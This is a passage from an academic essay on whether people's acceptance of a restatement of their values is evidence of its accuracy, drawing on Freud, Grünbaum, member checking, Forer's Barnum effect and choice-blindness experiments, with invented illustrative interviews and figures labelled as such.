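The paper is about constructions, by which Freud meant accounts of a piece of early history that the patient has forgotten. An analyst might tell a patient that he once thought of himself as the sole owner of his mother, that a new baby then disillusioned him, and that his father became more important to him afterwards. Rogers's client can compare a restatement with what she feels, but this patient has no memory to compare it with, because according to the theory he has repressed it. Freud therefore gave little weight to a direct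 answer and looked at what came with it or after it:

| Patient's response | Freud's reading |
|---|---|
| "Yes", followed at once by new memories that complete and extend the construction | Confirmation |
| "Yes" and nothing more | Of no value; it may be empty, or a way of keeping something else hidden |
| "No" | Usually resistance, and a sign that the construction is incomplete; rarely real dissent |
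| "I've never thought of that" | Confirmation |
| An association that resembles the content of the construction | Support |
| Worse symptoms, in a patient with strong motives against recovery | The construction is right or nearly right |
| No reaction, then or later | The construction is wrong |

The first two rows improve on treating agreement as verification. A patient can say yes for many reasons, but producing a memory the analyst knew nothing about seems to require more than the wish to agree.

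The critic still has a point about the other rows. Several responses count in favour of a construction, but only a lack of response counts against it, and a plain "no" hardly ever does. Freud said in his defence that an analyst claims no authority for a construction, doesn't argue with a patient who rejects it, and waits for the rest of the analysis to show whether it is right. But if the analyst interprets the rest of the analysis by the same rules, the patient has few ways to show that the construction is wrong.

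Freud's example of an association shows how weak this kind of support can be. A colleague brought his wife to Freud because she refused to sleep with her husband, and Freud warned her that this might harm her husband's health or the marriage. The colleague suddenly remarked that an Englishman whom Freud had diagnosed with a brain tumour had died too. Freud took the "too" to mean that he was right again. The remark was unprompted, but it showed the colleague's faith in Freud's judgement, which is no evidence about the marriage.

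Freud made two admissions near the end of the paper that weaken the test further. He wrote that quite often the patient never recovers the memory but becomes convinced that the construction is true, and that this conviction does as much therapeutic good as the memory would have. Other patients responded to a construction by recalling faces, rooms or even furniture, but not the event itself. They called these recollections "unnaturally distinct", and the analyst had supplied none of the details. Freud compared the recollections to hallucinations and reported that nothing further came of them, so even he did not treat vividness and novelty as enough to confirm a construction.

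### When acceptance is what makes the words right

Freud treated the patient's assent as poor evidence about a fact that held whether or not the patient accepted it. Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested that for some descriptions there may be no such independent fact. Read and Hutchinson, in *Therapy*, discuss his remark about showing people the misleading comparisons behind their philosophical confusions. Wittgenstein wrote that we can't convict someone of a mistake until he acknowledges that our wording captures what he felt, because his acknowledgement makes the wording correct. He then added "Psychoanalysis" in brackets. Elsewhere he observed that we need a speaker's consent to determine the grammar of a language, but not the stars' consent to determine their orbits. Read and Hutchinson take his point to be that people commit themselves to words, and so make them their own, by standing by them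 on reflection.

If this is right about values, a person can wrongly accept a restatement only if they are insincere or haven't thought about it. I find that plausible for what somebody meant. When Maya says she was talking about attention and not a roof, it is hard to imagine what could show that she was wrong.

It is less plausible for claims about what motivates her. Franciotti (2017) writes in *Wittgenstein on Freud's Psychoanalysis* that, for Wittgenstein, a patient who accepts an explanation of why he laughed has accepted a reason for the laugh, while its cause has to be found by experiment. On that view, the patient would have no authority over the claim about motivation. Franciotti also considers the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that reasons are a kind of cause. If I say that I visited my aunt because she was lonely, I normally mean that her loneliness got me to go, and I could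 be wrong about that however sincerely I endorse it.

Wittgenstein also did not think that people accept Freud's explanations because they are true. Syrigos's *Wittgenstein on Freud's Interpretation of Dreams* quotes a 1946 conversation in which he described the "inducement to say, 'Yes, of course, it must be like that'" and attributed it to a powerful mythology. Muench's *The Analogy Between Psychoanalysis and Wittgenstein's Later Philosophical Methods* (1993) takes its epigraph from another of these conversations, in which he said there was no way to rule out that the whole result of an analysis was "delusion". He said that people are inclined to accept it and that it makes certain ways of thinking and behaving easier for them.

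One critic whom Franciotti discusses sees a contradiction here, since the patient can't have the final say if what he says comes from a mythology. Franciotti replies that the two points are connected, because the analyst's persuasion leads the patient to assent. That removes the contradiction, but anyone who treats acceptance as decisive then has to ask how the interviewer obtained it.

### Grünbaum's objection

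The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum made suggestion the centre of his case against Freud in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984). His argument threatens the new memories as well as the "yes", and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Over many sessions a patient learns what the analyst expects, from the questions, from the interpretations, and from which remarks the analyst takes up or lets pass.

2. The patient depends on the analyst and wants approval, so is inclined to accept a construction whether or not it is true.

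3. The same influence affects the memories, dreams and associations that come next. From everything that comes to mind, the patient is more likely to report what fits.

4. New material can therefore follow a false construction as readily as a true one, so its arrival doesn't tell the analyst which kind it was.

5. A large amount of such material agreeing with itself is no better, because the analyst's expectations may have shaped all of it.

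The sociologist Gagnon (1967) had already described how the second and third steps might look in practice. A patient may confess to ugly or unhappy desires, some of them false, to soothe an analyst who "also has a need for a few 'good sessions'".

Freud knew about the problem of suggestion, and Grünbaum credits him with a serious attempt to solve it. In lectures of 1917, Freud argued that a patient overcomes his conflicts only if the ideas the analyst gives him tally with what is real in him. Grünbaum called this the Tally Argument and identified two premises: only psychoanalysis gives patients correct insight into the causes of their neurosis, and only such insight cures the neurosis for good. If both were true, lasting cures would be evidence for the analyst's constructions. But some people recover without treatment, and others with therapies that reject Freud's theory, so Grünbaum concluded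 that cures provide no such evidence. Freud's own admission that a patient's conviction can work as well as a recovered memory also supports this conclusion. Without the Tally Argument, Grünbaum thought, analysts need evidence from outside the consulting room.

The analysts had an answer to the third step. Gagnon reports that they commonly felt a wrong construction has no effect on the patient, while an accurate one brings out more repressed material. Freud called the danger of suggestion "enormously exaggerated" and said he had never misused suggestion in his own practice. This answer assumes that analysts can recognise when a construction has had no effect, which is the point in dispute.

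A better reply is that patients also correct their analysts. In a 1920 passage that Franciotti quotes, Freud describes a second phase of treatment in which patients work on the material themselves and confirm, supplement and correct the physician's inferences. Suggestion explains agreement more easily than correction, because a patient who corrects the analyst departs from what the analyst proposed. Franciotti answers that by then the patient has learned to produce psychoanalytic explanations without help. I think correction is still some evidence against suggestion, though a patient can be talked into the outline of a story and then correct many of its details.

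Grünbaum's argument shows that suggestion could produce the confirmations, but not how often it does. According to Freud, a single wrong construction does no harm and drops out as if the analyst had never made it. If so, analysts could have offered a few deliberately wrong constructions and counted how many produced new memories, but Freud mentions no such trial.

### Member checking

In *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba recommended member checking, in which social researchers take their material back to the people it came from. A researcher may simply sum up an answer during the interview and ask whether the summary is right. Researchers also send participants transcripts or lists of themes, or go through a draft report with them at the end of a study. Participants can correct facts, add things they left out, object to an interpretation or ask the researcher to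 remove a remark.

Lincoln and Guba called member checking the most crucial technique for establishing credibility, partly because they doubted that researchers could compare an account of people's lives with a single reality independent of how those people see it. For them, a credible account was one that the participants would recognise as an adequate picture of their own world, so the researcher had to ask them. This is close to Wittgenstein's remark about acknowledgement. But Lincoln and Guba also warned that members of a group may share a myth or keep up a front, and so could all approve a report that repeats it.

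Participants who get this chance may change very little. If the text is a transcript, anyone can check whether they were right to leave it alone by comparing it with the recording. If it is a researcher's interpretation, it is harder to tell why they changed so little. The interpretation could have been good, or nobody may have wanted to argue.

People have ordinary reasons for not wanting to argue. A hospital cleaner who gets twelve pages of analysis from a university researcher she liked may assume that the researcher knows best, or may skim it after a shift and reply that it looks fine. If she doesn't reply, her silence isn't agreement either. Rejections can also mislead. A manager who sees in print that he called his staff lazy may object to the quotation even though it is accurate.

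The stronger defence of member checking is that it gives participants a chance to correct mistakes and to decide what others may publish about them. This defence doesn't require treating approval as proof. It bears on the authority claim, where it matters a good deal that the cleaner saw the text and could have withdrawn it, even if her "looks fine" proves very little about the analysis.

### Detail the interviewer did not supply

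Freud's demand for new material can be useful even without his theory. After someone accepts a restatement, the interviewer can wait to see whether the person adds relevant detail that the interviewer neither provided nor asked for. Grünbaum's objection then becomes a question about how independent that detail is of the interviewer.

The invented interviews with 1,000 restatements show how much this matters. In the worse of the two, people accepted 890 restatements, of which 570 were right and 320 wrong, so an acceptance was correct 64% of the time. If new detail follows 70% of the right acceptances (399) and only 10% of the wrong ones (32), then 93% of the acceptances with new detail are right, against 37% of those without it. But if the interviewer has been hinting at what would fit, and new detail follows 60% of the wrong acceptances (192), then only 68% of the acceptances with new detail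 are right, slightly more than the 64% for all acceptances.

The detail must also be less likely under a rival restatement. Anyone can describe the furniture in a room, as Freud's patients did, and a fluent talker will add details to a value they don't hold. Sometimes the new detail is evidence against the wording, as when the woman with the "Religious Adherence" card brought up Muslims and Buddhists.

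Suppose an interviewer asks Owen, a heating engineer, how a chatbot should answer a man whose friend has shown him a hopeless business plan. "Tell him it's hopeless," Owen says. The interviewer suggests that he values being honest with people even when it hurts, and Owen says yes. If he adds that honesty is very important to him, he has only repeated the suggestion. If the interviewer asks for an example and he remembers telling a customer that her boiler was finished, that is slightly better evidence, but most heating engineers could give a similar example.

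Suppose instead that the interviewer pauses and Owen goes on. Last winter he found that his brother's boiler was leaking fumes. He switched it off at once, but waited until the children were in bed to tell his brother what a new one would cost, because "you don't do that to a man in front of his kids". Nobody had mentioned timing, children or saving face. The story partly fits the restatement, since Owen did tell his brother. But he also took care to make the news hurt less, which shows that "even when it hurts" was the interviewer's idea of honesty.

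A better wording might be that Owen tells people bad news plainly, at a moment when they can take it in without being shamed. His story would support that wording much less if the interviewer had asked beforehand whether he picks his moment, because Owen would then have known what to look for. The story is still only his account of one evening, though his brother could say whether it happened that way.

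## Personality sketches that nearly everyone accepts

Few people could have told Owen's story about his brother's boiler, but a description can also win agreement because it fits almost anybody. The American psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated this in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He used "personal validation" to mean testing a claim about a client by asking the client whether it is correct, which is how an interviewer tests a restatement.

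Forer gave the 39 students in his introductory psychology class a questionnaire about the hobbies, reading and secret hopes of their ideal person. A week later each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book. Because there was a quiz that day, he could seat the students two places apart without arousing suspicion, so nobody saw a neighbour's copy.

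The students rated how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality, from 0 to 5. One gave it a 2, four gave it a 3, eighteen a 4 and sixteen a 5, for a mean of 4.26. Forer then read out the first statement and asked who had found something similar in their own sketch. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing.

Of the 39 students, 38 marked "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" as true. The statement doesn't specify how often or about what, so one occasion of self-criticism is enough to make it fit. Another statement described the students as sociable at some times and reserved at others, and 34 accepted it. But only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were "pretty unrealistic", and the average student accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements.

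Only two students marked all 13 statements as true, so at least 14 of the 16 who gave the sketch a perfect score then rejected or doubted part of it. Forer accused such students of disregarding their own criticisms. That is a little harsh, since they gave the overall rating before going through the statements one at a time. Still, the result supports his conclusion that overall ratings mislead more than ratings of single statements. An interviewer who asks whether a whole values card is accurate also gets an overall rating.

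For the most part, the students were right about themselves. In their review, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, Dickson and Kelly (1985) point out that people accept many such statements because the statements do fit them. The students' mistake was to think the questionnaire had found something out. If an interviewer told Maya that she cares about her family, she would sincerely and correctly say yes, but her answer would not help the interviewer learn what she thinks about the care home.

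### What raises acceptance

People rate a generic text as more accurate if they believe it is about them. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1972 experiment by Snyder and Larson, who told one group that a personality sketch had been derived specifically for them and another that it was generally true of people. The first group thought it fitted them better. Several later studies found the same effect, though a few found only a nonsignificant trend. A values card offered to someone as their own benefits from the same effect.

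People also accept a description more readily when it is favourable. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, had 238 adults give their birth details, take a short personality test and play an investment game. The participants then read predictions about their future investing that supposedly came from astrology, their personality type or an AI system. The researchers had written all of the predictions beforehand. A randomly chosen half of the participants read that they were rational investors who would earn above-average returns. The other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. Participants rated the unfavourable predictions 1.19 points lower for validity on a seven-point scale.

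Since the assignment was random, both groups should have had about the same number of rational investors. The gap could therefore mean that people like flattery, or that most of them had played sensibly and "rational" fitted more of them. Dickson and Kelly mention the same problem in older studies, where making a sketch kinder often made it true of more people. The same 238 participants also found the favourable predictions more personalised, according to Lee's 2024 thesis, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*. So people may feel that a text is about them in particular partly because it is favourable.

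The assessor's status matters mainly when the sketch is unfavourable, which people accept more readily from someone they look up to. In one study in the review, students with no experience tested their friends and gave them a generic sketch, and 75% of the friends rated it good or excellent. Saying that a computer had scored the test didn't help much either. Lee and colleagues' participants found the AI predictions about as valid as those from personality psychology, and the astrological ones somewhat less valid. An interviewer, human or not, probably needs little authority to get people to agree with a flattering card.

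People's answers also depend on how the question is worded. Dickson and Kelly report that Greene's students called a generic sketch accurate but did not say that it described them as unique people when he asked directly. Harris and Greene later compared a generic sketch with students' real test results and with the same results inverted. The students rated the generic sketch as the most accurate of the three and the least individual. An interviewer who asks only about accuracy may therefore favour cards that would fit anyone. A second question would help, such as whether the card would fit most people the person knows.

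### Picking one's own profile

If people have to choose between several profiles, they can't simply agree with all of them. In *Double-Blind Test of Astrology*, Carlson (1983) gave 56 people their own results from a standard personality test of 480 true-or-false questions, along with the results of two strangers. They chose their own 44.6% of the time, which was not significantly better than the one-third expected from guessing. Another 50 people were each given the set of someone they were matched with, which didn't include their own results, and 42% picked that person's profile. Whether a profile was someone's own therefore made almost no difference to whether they chose it. But the results came as graphs with 18 scales, and Carlson thought some people may have found them hard to relate to.

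In *Science versus the stars* (2008), Wyman and Vyse found that 52 college students could tell their own personality test summary from a stranger's more often than chance, but could not do this with astrological readings. *Psychology vs Astrology* (Neuroskeptic, 2012), a blog post about the study, puts the success rate for the test summaries at about 80%. If everyone who recognised their summary chose correctly and the rest guessed, about 60% recognised it and 40% did not, even though they had answered the questions themselves only three weeks earlier. Some of those who did not may have been given the summary of a stranger much like them.

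The same students also rated how accurate the summaries were, and their ratings showed the Barnum effect for both the test and the astrology. Their choices distinguished the test from the astrology, so asking people to choose can reveal a difference that is hard to see in their ratings.

How well people pick out their own description also depends on the alternatives. Opposites make poor decoys because they are usually easy to spot. *AI and My Values* (2026) included an AI persona built to contradict participants' values, and most participants recognised it as wrong.

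### The belief that people are good deep down

People may be especially ready to accept favourable wording when it describes their values. In 2014 the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe published experiments on the "true self", meaning who a person is deep down. Participants were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. What they considered good depended on their own values, so people with different politics could disagree about which side of the same person was the real one. In 2018 Julian De Freitas and colleagues found the same tendency in people with a low opinion of humanity, and in Russia, Singapore and Colombia.

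Suppose an interviewer asks Carl how a chatbot should advise a woman whose brother wants a third loan. "Not a penny," Carl says. "Let him find out what it's like." The interviewer suggests that Carl cares about people learning to stand on their own feet. If Carl believes there is something good deep down in everyone, he will expect to find something good behind his own remark, and the interviewer has just offered it. He may say yes even if he spoke out of resentment of people who always get bailed out.

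That is an inference from the research, because Newman, Bloom and Knobe asked people to judge others and did not offer anyone a kinder version of their own opinion. The kind wording may also be correct, as it was for Maya, whose first answer sounded harsh but came from concern for her grandmother. But the interviewer probably shares the belief in a good true self, and anyone who later compares the card with the transcript may share it too, so neither is a reliable check on the other.

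An investigator could measure how much a warm tone raises acceptance by writing a warm and a plain version of each restatement, both of which would lead to the same choices. Carl's plain version might say that he would refuse money to anyone who could manage without it. Each person would see one version at random. If many more people accepted the warm versions, the difference would be due to the tone.

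### Restatements drawn from a person's own stories

A defender of value interviews can reply that a restatement is nothing like a horoscope, because it comes from one person's stories and many people would reject the one Maya accepted. The review partly supports this reply, since people can often easily tell true feedback from false when it is specific. But Marks and Kammann found that students would accept even specific feedback that was wrong, though without much enthusiasm.

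The reply also depends on the card containing only what the person said. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 simulated users and asked them to do things like choose a birthday gift for the user or describe the user's apartment. A separate model judged that 35% to 49% of the claims about users, depending on the model, rested on stereotypes or on nothing. On a sample of 400 claims, a human annotator agreed with 95% of the judging model's verdicts on whether a claim went too far.

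Those rates don't apply directly to a value interview, which gives the model more information and asks it to summarise. Even among Sun and colleagues' tasks, the rate varied from 27% to 59%, depending on how much the model had to imagine. But the "Religious Adherence" card, with its "feelings of loyalty and blessing", shows the same kind of error. Dickson and Kelly list statements that are typical of the reader's own group as one variety of Barnum statement, and this one would suit many believers. The owner of a card may therefore easily accept an added stereotype.

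Forer also thought that nearly every trait exists in everyone to some degree, and that people differ in how strong their traits are relative to each other. Values seem similar, so his point applies even to a card with no additions. Most of us care about both honesty and kindness, and Owen differs from other people in what he does when the two conflict. Adding the kitchen and the boiler to his card would make it more detailed, but to make it specific to him, the interviewer has to write down what he would give up for what.

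### Two cards for Owen

Here are two invented cards that an interviewer might write after hearing about the boiler.

| | Vague card | Specific card |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Caring Honesty | Bad News in Private |
| Summary | Be truthful with people in a way that respects their feelings. | Tell people all of the bad news, but wait until nobody is there whose respect they are afraid of losing. |
| What to pay attention to | Moments when honesty matters; what the other person is feeling; chances to build trust | Dangers that can't wait for the conversation; who else would hear; any part of the cost still unsaid |

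Owen would probably accept either card, and both describe him correctly. Hardly anyone else would object to "Caring Honesty", but people who think waiting is a form of lying would reject "Bad News in Private", and so would people who prefer to hold back the worst of the news.

To test this, investigators could interview 400 people and write a vague and a specific card from each interview. Each person would then see only one card, either their own or a stranger's, with 100 people in each of the four groups. The investigators would introduce every card as the result of that person's interview, and explain the deception afterwards, as Forer did. The results might look like this (again invented):

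| Type of card | Accepted when it was their own | Accepted when it was a stranger's | Chance that an accepted card was their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 95 of 100 | 88 of 100 | 52% |
| Specific | 90 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 78% |

People accept vague cards from their own interviews more often than specific ones, but accepting a vague card is almost no evidence of whose interview it came from. Moral Graph Elicitation's 95% acceptance rate for matched cards has no corresponding rate for strangers' cards. Some of the 25 people who accepted a stranger's specific card may share the value.

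The investigators should also test whether people accept a near miss. They could change only the summary on Owen's card, so that it recommends giving people bad news in private and leaving out whatever would only frighten them. That version is just as warm and keeps the setting of his story, but it would have let him hide the price of a new boiler from his brother. If people accept near misses like this as readily as their real cards, they are agreeing to the tone and the setting, and the interviewer hasn't found out what they would do when honesty and kindness conflict.

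Investigators could avoid the deception by warning everyone that some of the cards belong to other people. But believing that a text is personal makes people more likely to accept it, and the warning would remove that belief. The test would then measure how well people spot a wrong card when they are looking for one, and would probably underestimate how often they accept one in an ordinary interview.

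## People who defend answers they never gave

Interviewers often ask people why they said yes, and a good reason makes the agreement look more solid. In 1977 the American psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people can give such reasons sincerely and be wrong. In one experiment they laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a row and asked people which they preferred. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, as Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions*. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. They cited the quality or the knit, according to Strandberg (2020) in *The malleability of political attitudes*.

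This bears on the motivation claim, because someone who says a value guides their choices is also naming a cause. Asking what they paid attention to, as the values-card chatbot does, doesn't remove the problem. People in the experiment may really have paid attention to the knit, but it was the same in all four pairs, so it can't have determined which pair they chose.

Identical stockings are an extreme case, because nothing about them could justify preferring one pair. When Maya compares two ways of looking after an old man, the options differ in something she cares about, so her stated reason is more likely to be the real one. The result also holds only for the group, since any one person who took the right-hand pair might have taken it anyway. Later researchers avoided this problem by changing a person's answer and asking that person to explain the changed answer.

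### How researchers reverse an answer

Choice blindness means failing to notice that one's recorded choice or answer has been altered, and often defending the altered version. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues first demonstrated it in 2005 with a card trick. Participants pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues, 2014) reports that participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and that 70% had still gone unnoticed by the end of the experiment. Some participants praised features that only the face they were handed had, so those features can't have been why they made their original choice.

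Most people have little at stake in preferring one stranger's face to another. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried a similar trick with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news.

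A lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page on the clipboard. The slip had statements for participants to rate, and the page beneath had reversed versions of them. When participants folded the first page back to fill in the second, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back of the clipboard and stayed there. When they turned back to the first page, their ratings appeared beside the reversed statements. Someone who had given an 8 to forbidding large-scale government surveillance of email now appeared to have given an 8 to permitting it.

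The experimenter asked participants to read out three answers, two of them reversed, and checked each one with a question such as "so you do agree that…?" A value interviewer does much the same when they offer a restatement. The reversed answers served as decoys, because the researchers knew they were the opposite of what the participant had answered.

Participants corrected 47% of the reversed answers, most of them on the spot. That count is generous because it includes people who said only in the debriefing that something had felt wrong. Most participants had two chances to miss a reversal, and 69% accepted at least one. Three raters who didn't know the participants' original ratings then judged transcripts of what the participants had said. All three agreed that 53% of the participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of at least one original answer.

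People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice the reversals, but participants still missed 31% of those where they had originally chosen a 1 or a 9. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice than anyone else.

Hall and colleagues doubt that the people who accepted a reversal had no real opinion to begin with, since that would mean about half of Swedes had no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. They are equally reluctant to blame the rating scale, because much survey research relies on similar scales. They suggest that people are more flexible about moral questions than they appear, and that this may not be a bad thing when the questions are so complicated. It is still a problem for an interviewer, because a flexible person could sincerely accept either of two opposite restatements.

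### Political opinions and political loyalties

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried a bolder version shortly before Sweden's 2010 election. While each participant rated 12 campaign issues, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form that favoured the opposing coalition, then stuck it over the original. The researchers altered an average of 6.8 answers for each of 113 participants. Participants explained about four of their altered answers and corrected 22% of those. 47% of participants corrected none, and the rest corrected one to four.

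A more striking result from the same study concerns the total score, not the individual answers. After the discussion, the experimenter added up the answers in front of the participant to show which coalition they favoured. The total came out on the wrong side for 92% of participants, and all of them accepted it as theirs. They had little basis for disputing it because they had already let most of the false answers stand.

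Participants also said how they meant to vote, before and after. On a 100-point scale, their intentions moved by an average of 16 points towards the false total, compared with 2 points towards the true total in a control group whose answers had not been altered. One in ten switched from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from supporting one to being undecided. About half of those who didn't move explained that they identified with their own side or had voted for it before.

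Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) adapted the study for Argentina's 2015 presidential election in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, and found people even more loyal to their candidates. In face-to-face interviews, 56 people noticed 40% of the altered answers. None of them switched candidates, although the experimenter had shown them a total that favoured the other one.

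In an online version, the software altered two answers for each of 2,472 people, then asked them about each one, including whether they wanted to change it. They left 55% of the altered answers unchanged. But the software had moved each answer only just across the midpoint, to 40 or 60 out of 100, so some people may have thought the change too small to correct. Participants also felt less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they kept the altered answers. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection, but people may feel less sure of any answer that close to the middle.

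Americans seem to have been easier to influence during the 2016 campaign. In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to the competing candidates, at least temporarily.

So people can defend single answers that aren't theirs and still refuse a conclusion that conflicts with who they think they are. Some values resemble party loyalty in this respect. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card kept insisting on her condition about Christians, even after the chatbot tried to reassure her. Owen had never needed to put into words how much bad news to tell somebody until an interviewer asked, so his view may be closer to an opinion on the petrol tax.

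### A week later

In both earlier Swedish surveys, the researchers revealed the trick straight after the session, so they could not tell how long its effects would have lasted. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week. They ran the same experiment twice at Lund University, with 140 participants and then 232.

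Participants used a tablet to rate 12 political proposals from 0 to 100. The software then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale. The researchers randomly chose half of the participants to read out each proposal and state their answer. The others also had to explain why they held that view. Participants could press a button to change any answer, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

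A few minutes later they rated the same proposals again on paper, and then once more after an average of 6.3 days in the first experiment and 6.8 in the second. The table combines the two experiments and gives the average movement from the original answer towards the false one, in points on the 100-point scale.

| What the participant did with the false answer | A few minutes later | About a week later |
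|---|---|---|
| Accepted it and only confirmed it | 20 | 10 |
| Accepted it and argued for it | 30 | 20 |
| Corrected it | 3 to 4 | 2 |

After a week, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were on the opposite side of the scale from the original answer. The same was true of 12% and 17% of the answers the software had not altered, which gives an idea of how much opinions change anyway.

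Strandberg and colleagues think that people work out what they believe partly from what they think they said, and that producing arguments gives them further evidence. On this account, participants drew a reasonable conclusion from misleading information. That differs from changing one's mind in an open conversation, because these participants didn't know there was anything to change.

The extra effect of explaining an answer is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers randomly assigned people to explain their answers or just confirm them, but they could not assign anyone to accept an altered answer. People who had to explain corrected about ten percentage points more of the altered answers, so those who still accepted them may have held weaker views and been easier to sway. Across all the altered answers, accepted or not, explaining added only about three points to the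 shift a few minutes later, and the difference was not statistically significant in either experiment.

This doesn't refute the finding. An extra ten points among the half that people accepted would average out to only about five across all the altered answers, so the effect is easy to miss in the wider comparison. People's confidence in their original answer also barely predicted how far they later moved, which counts against the idea that the acceptors who argued were just less sure of themselves.

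A false answer may influence people even if they reject it. In the second experiment, the participants who took longest to correct a false answer moved further towards it afterwards. The researchers had the impression that these participants often began to argue for the false position and then stopped. Someone who tries to make sense of a wrong restatement before rejecting it could be affected in the same way.

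This makes it harder to check a values card by interviewing the person again a week later. Someone who has accepted a wrong restatement and told a story in its support may describe the wrong value again, and the interviewer would count that as confirmation. Whether this happens with values is an open question, and Strandberg and colleagues list personal values among the subjects they would like to see tested.

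### What makes people object

In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Strandberg, Hall and colleagues (2019) looked for differences between people who catch alterations and people who don't. They altered three political answers for each of 118 participants, who corrected 58% of the alterations. Twenty-seven people caught all three, and 15 caught none.

Only the extremity of the original answer clearly predicted whether someone would correct it. Participants' ratings of how important each issue was to them and how committed they were to their view added little to the prediction. Political interest, enjoyment of hard thinking and a wish to be consistent also added little. With so few participants, the study could have missed modest effects, and in the larger 2018 experiment people did correct more of the answers they felt sure about. Still, an interviewer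 can't assume that someone who calls a value important would have noticed a mistake in how it was restated.

People gave three kinds of reason for their corrections, in roughly equal numbers. Some thought they had misread something, some blamed the tablet, and some said they had changed their mind (29% of corrections). The last group believed they had given the false answer and rejected it anyway. That is encouraging for interviews, where a person only has to notice that a wording is wrong now and needn't remember exactly what they said before.

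People sometimes notice that their answer has been switched and still don't object. In the 2025 paper *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues suggest that participants expect experimenters to be reliable and feel little urge to question them. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between faces on a computer, which always gave them a button to report that they had chosen the other face. Halfway through, a fake error message appeared. An actor playing a researcher then fixed the problem, either confidently or while admitting that he didn't really know how.

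At the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the bungling researcher reported the swap, compared with 11% of those who had met the confident one. By the last swap the figures were 30% and 15%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The groups were small, but the result fits the pattern across the paper's three experiments. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that produces polished cards may get fewer objections than one that admits it often misunderstands people.

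How researchers question people may matter even more. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Petitmengin and colleagues in which participants detected 33% of swaps under the usual procedure and 80% after an elicitation interview, a guided conversation that helps people recall an experience in detail. This result matters most for applying choice blindness to value interviews, because it suggests that careful questioning can remove much of the blindness.

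At the other extreme are people paid to rate chatbot replies. Wu asked 50 of them to choose the better of two replies and then explain their choice. Four times for each participant, the explanation page showed the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants reported only 9% of these swaps. One had chosen a reply explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the same participant praised the other reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, as "specific and accurate".

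Even here, people noticed more than they reported. Nine participants who had objected to none of the swaps later described the trick in a questionnaire, and some participants' explanations fitted the reply they had really chosen. Wu's study is a recent preprint with a small sample. If it holds up, defenders of interviews can fairly reply to defenders of preference capture that the quick comparisons used to train chatbots look more vulnerable to this error than people's moral opinions do.

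The rates vary widely from study to study, and the figures by person depend on how many answers the researchers altered:

| Study | What the researchers altered | Altered answers corrected | By person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, 2012 | Moral statements | 47% | 69% accepted at least one |
| Hall and colleagues, 2013 | Election issues | 22% of those explained | 47% corrected none |
| Rieznik and colleagues, face to face | Election issues | 40% | 86% accepted at least one |
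| Strandberg and colleagues, 2018 | Political proposals | 48% and 50% | 72% and 70% accepted at least one |
| Strandberg and colleagues, 2019 | Political issues | 58% | 77% accepted at least one |
| Wu | Choices between chatbot replies | 9% | 78% missed all four |

### From survey answers to value interviews

These experiments show that a fluent defence doesn't prove someone already held the view. The people who argued for surveillance a few minutes after opposing it were sincere, and the raters could tell which side they were on. If Owen accepts a restatement and then gives a sensible argument for honesty, an interviewer should treat that argument as weak evidence that he valued honesty beforehand.

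His story about his brother's boiler is still better evidence. The Swedish researchers asked people for reasons, not events from their lives, so their results don't show how often someone would find a memory to support a value they don't hold. A reversal can also go uncorrected in an interview without any trick, as when the woman with the "Religious Adherence" card let the chatbot say she habitually did something she regretted not doing.

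But the correction rates themselves may not hold in interviews. Most participants in these studies rated a dozen statements in quick succession, whereas an interviewer spends many minutes on one value. The researchers also gave participants false evidence of their own answers. A participant who saw their own mark beside a statement had to conclude that they had misread it, made a slip or changed their mind. When an interviewer restates a value wrongly, the mistake is the interviewer's, and the person only has to say "that's not what I meant". Some people will find that easier than questioning their own answer, but others would rather correct a form than contradict someone who has listened to them for fifteen minutes.

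An interview also gives people several chances to object. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of catching a mistake when they first hear the restatement, again when the interviewer asks for an example, and again when they read the finished card. If these chances were independent, they would miss only one mistake in eight. They probably aren't independent, because a person who misses the mistake at first may argue for it when asked for an example. If arguing does shift people's views, they would be less likely to catch the mistake on the card.

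On the other hand, people missed about half of these reversals, even though "forbidden" and "permitted" are opposites. Slight errors in an interviewer's restatement could be harder to notice.

### The missing experiment

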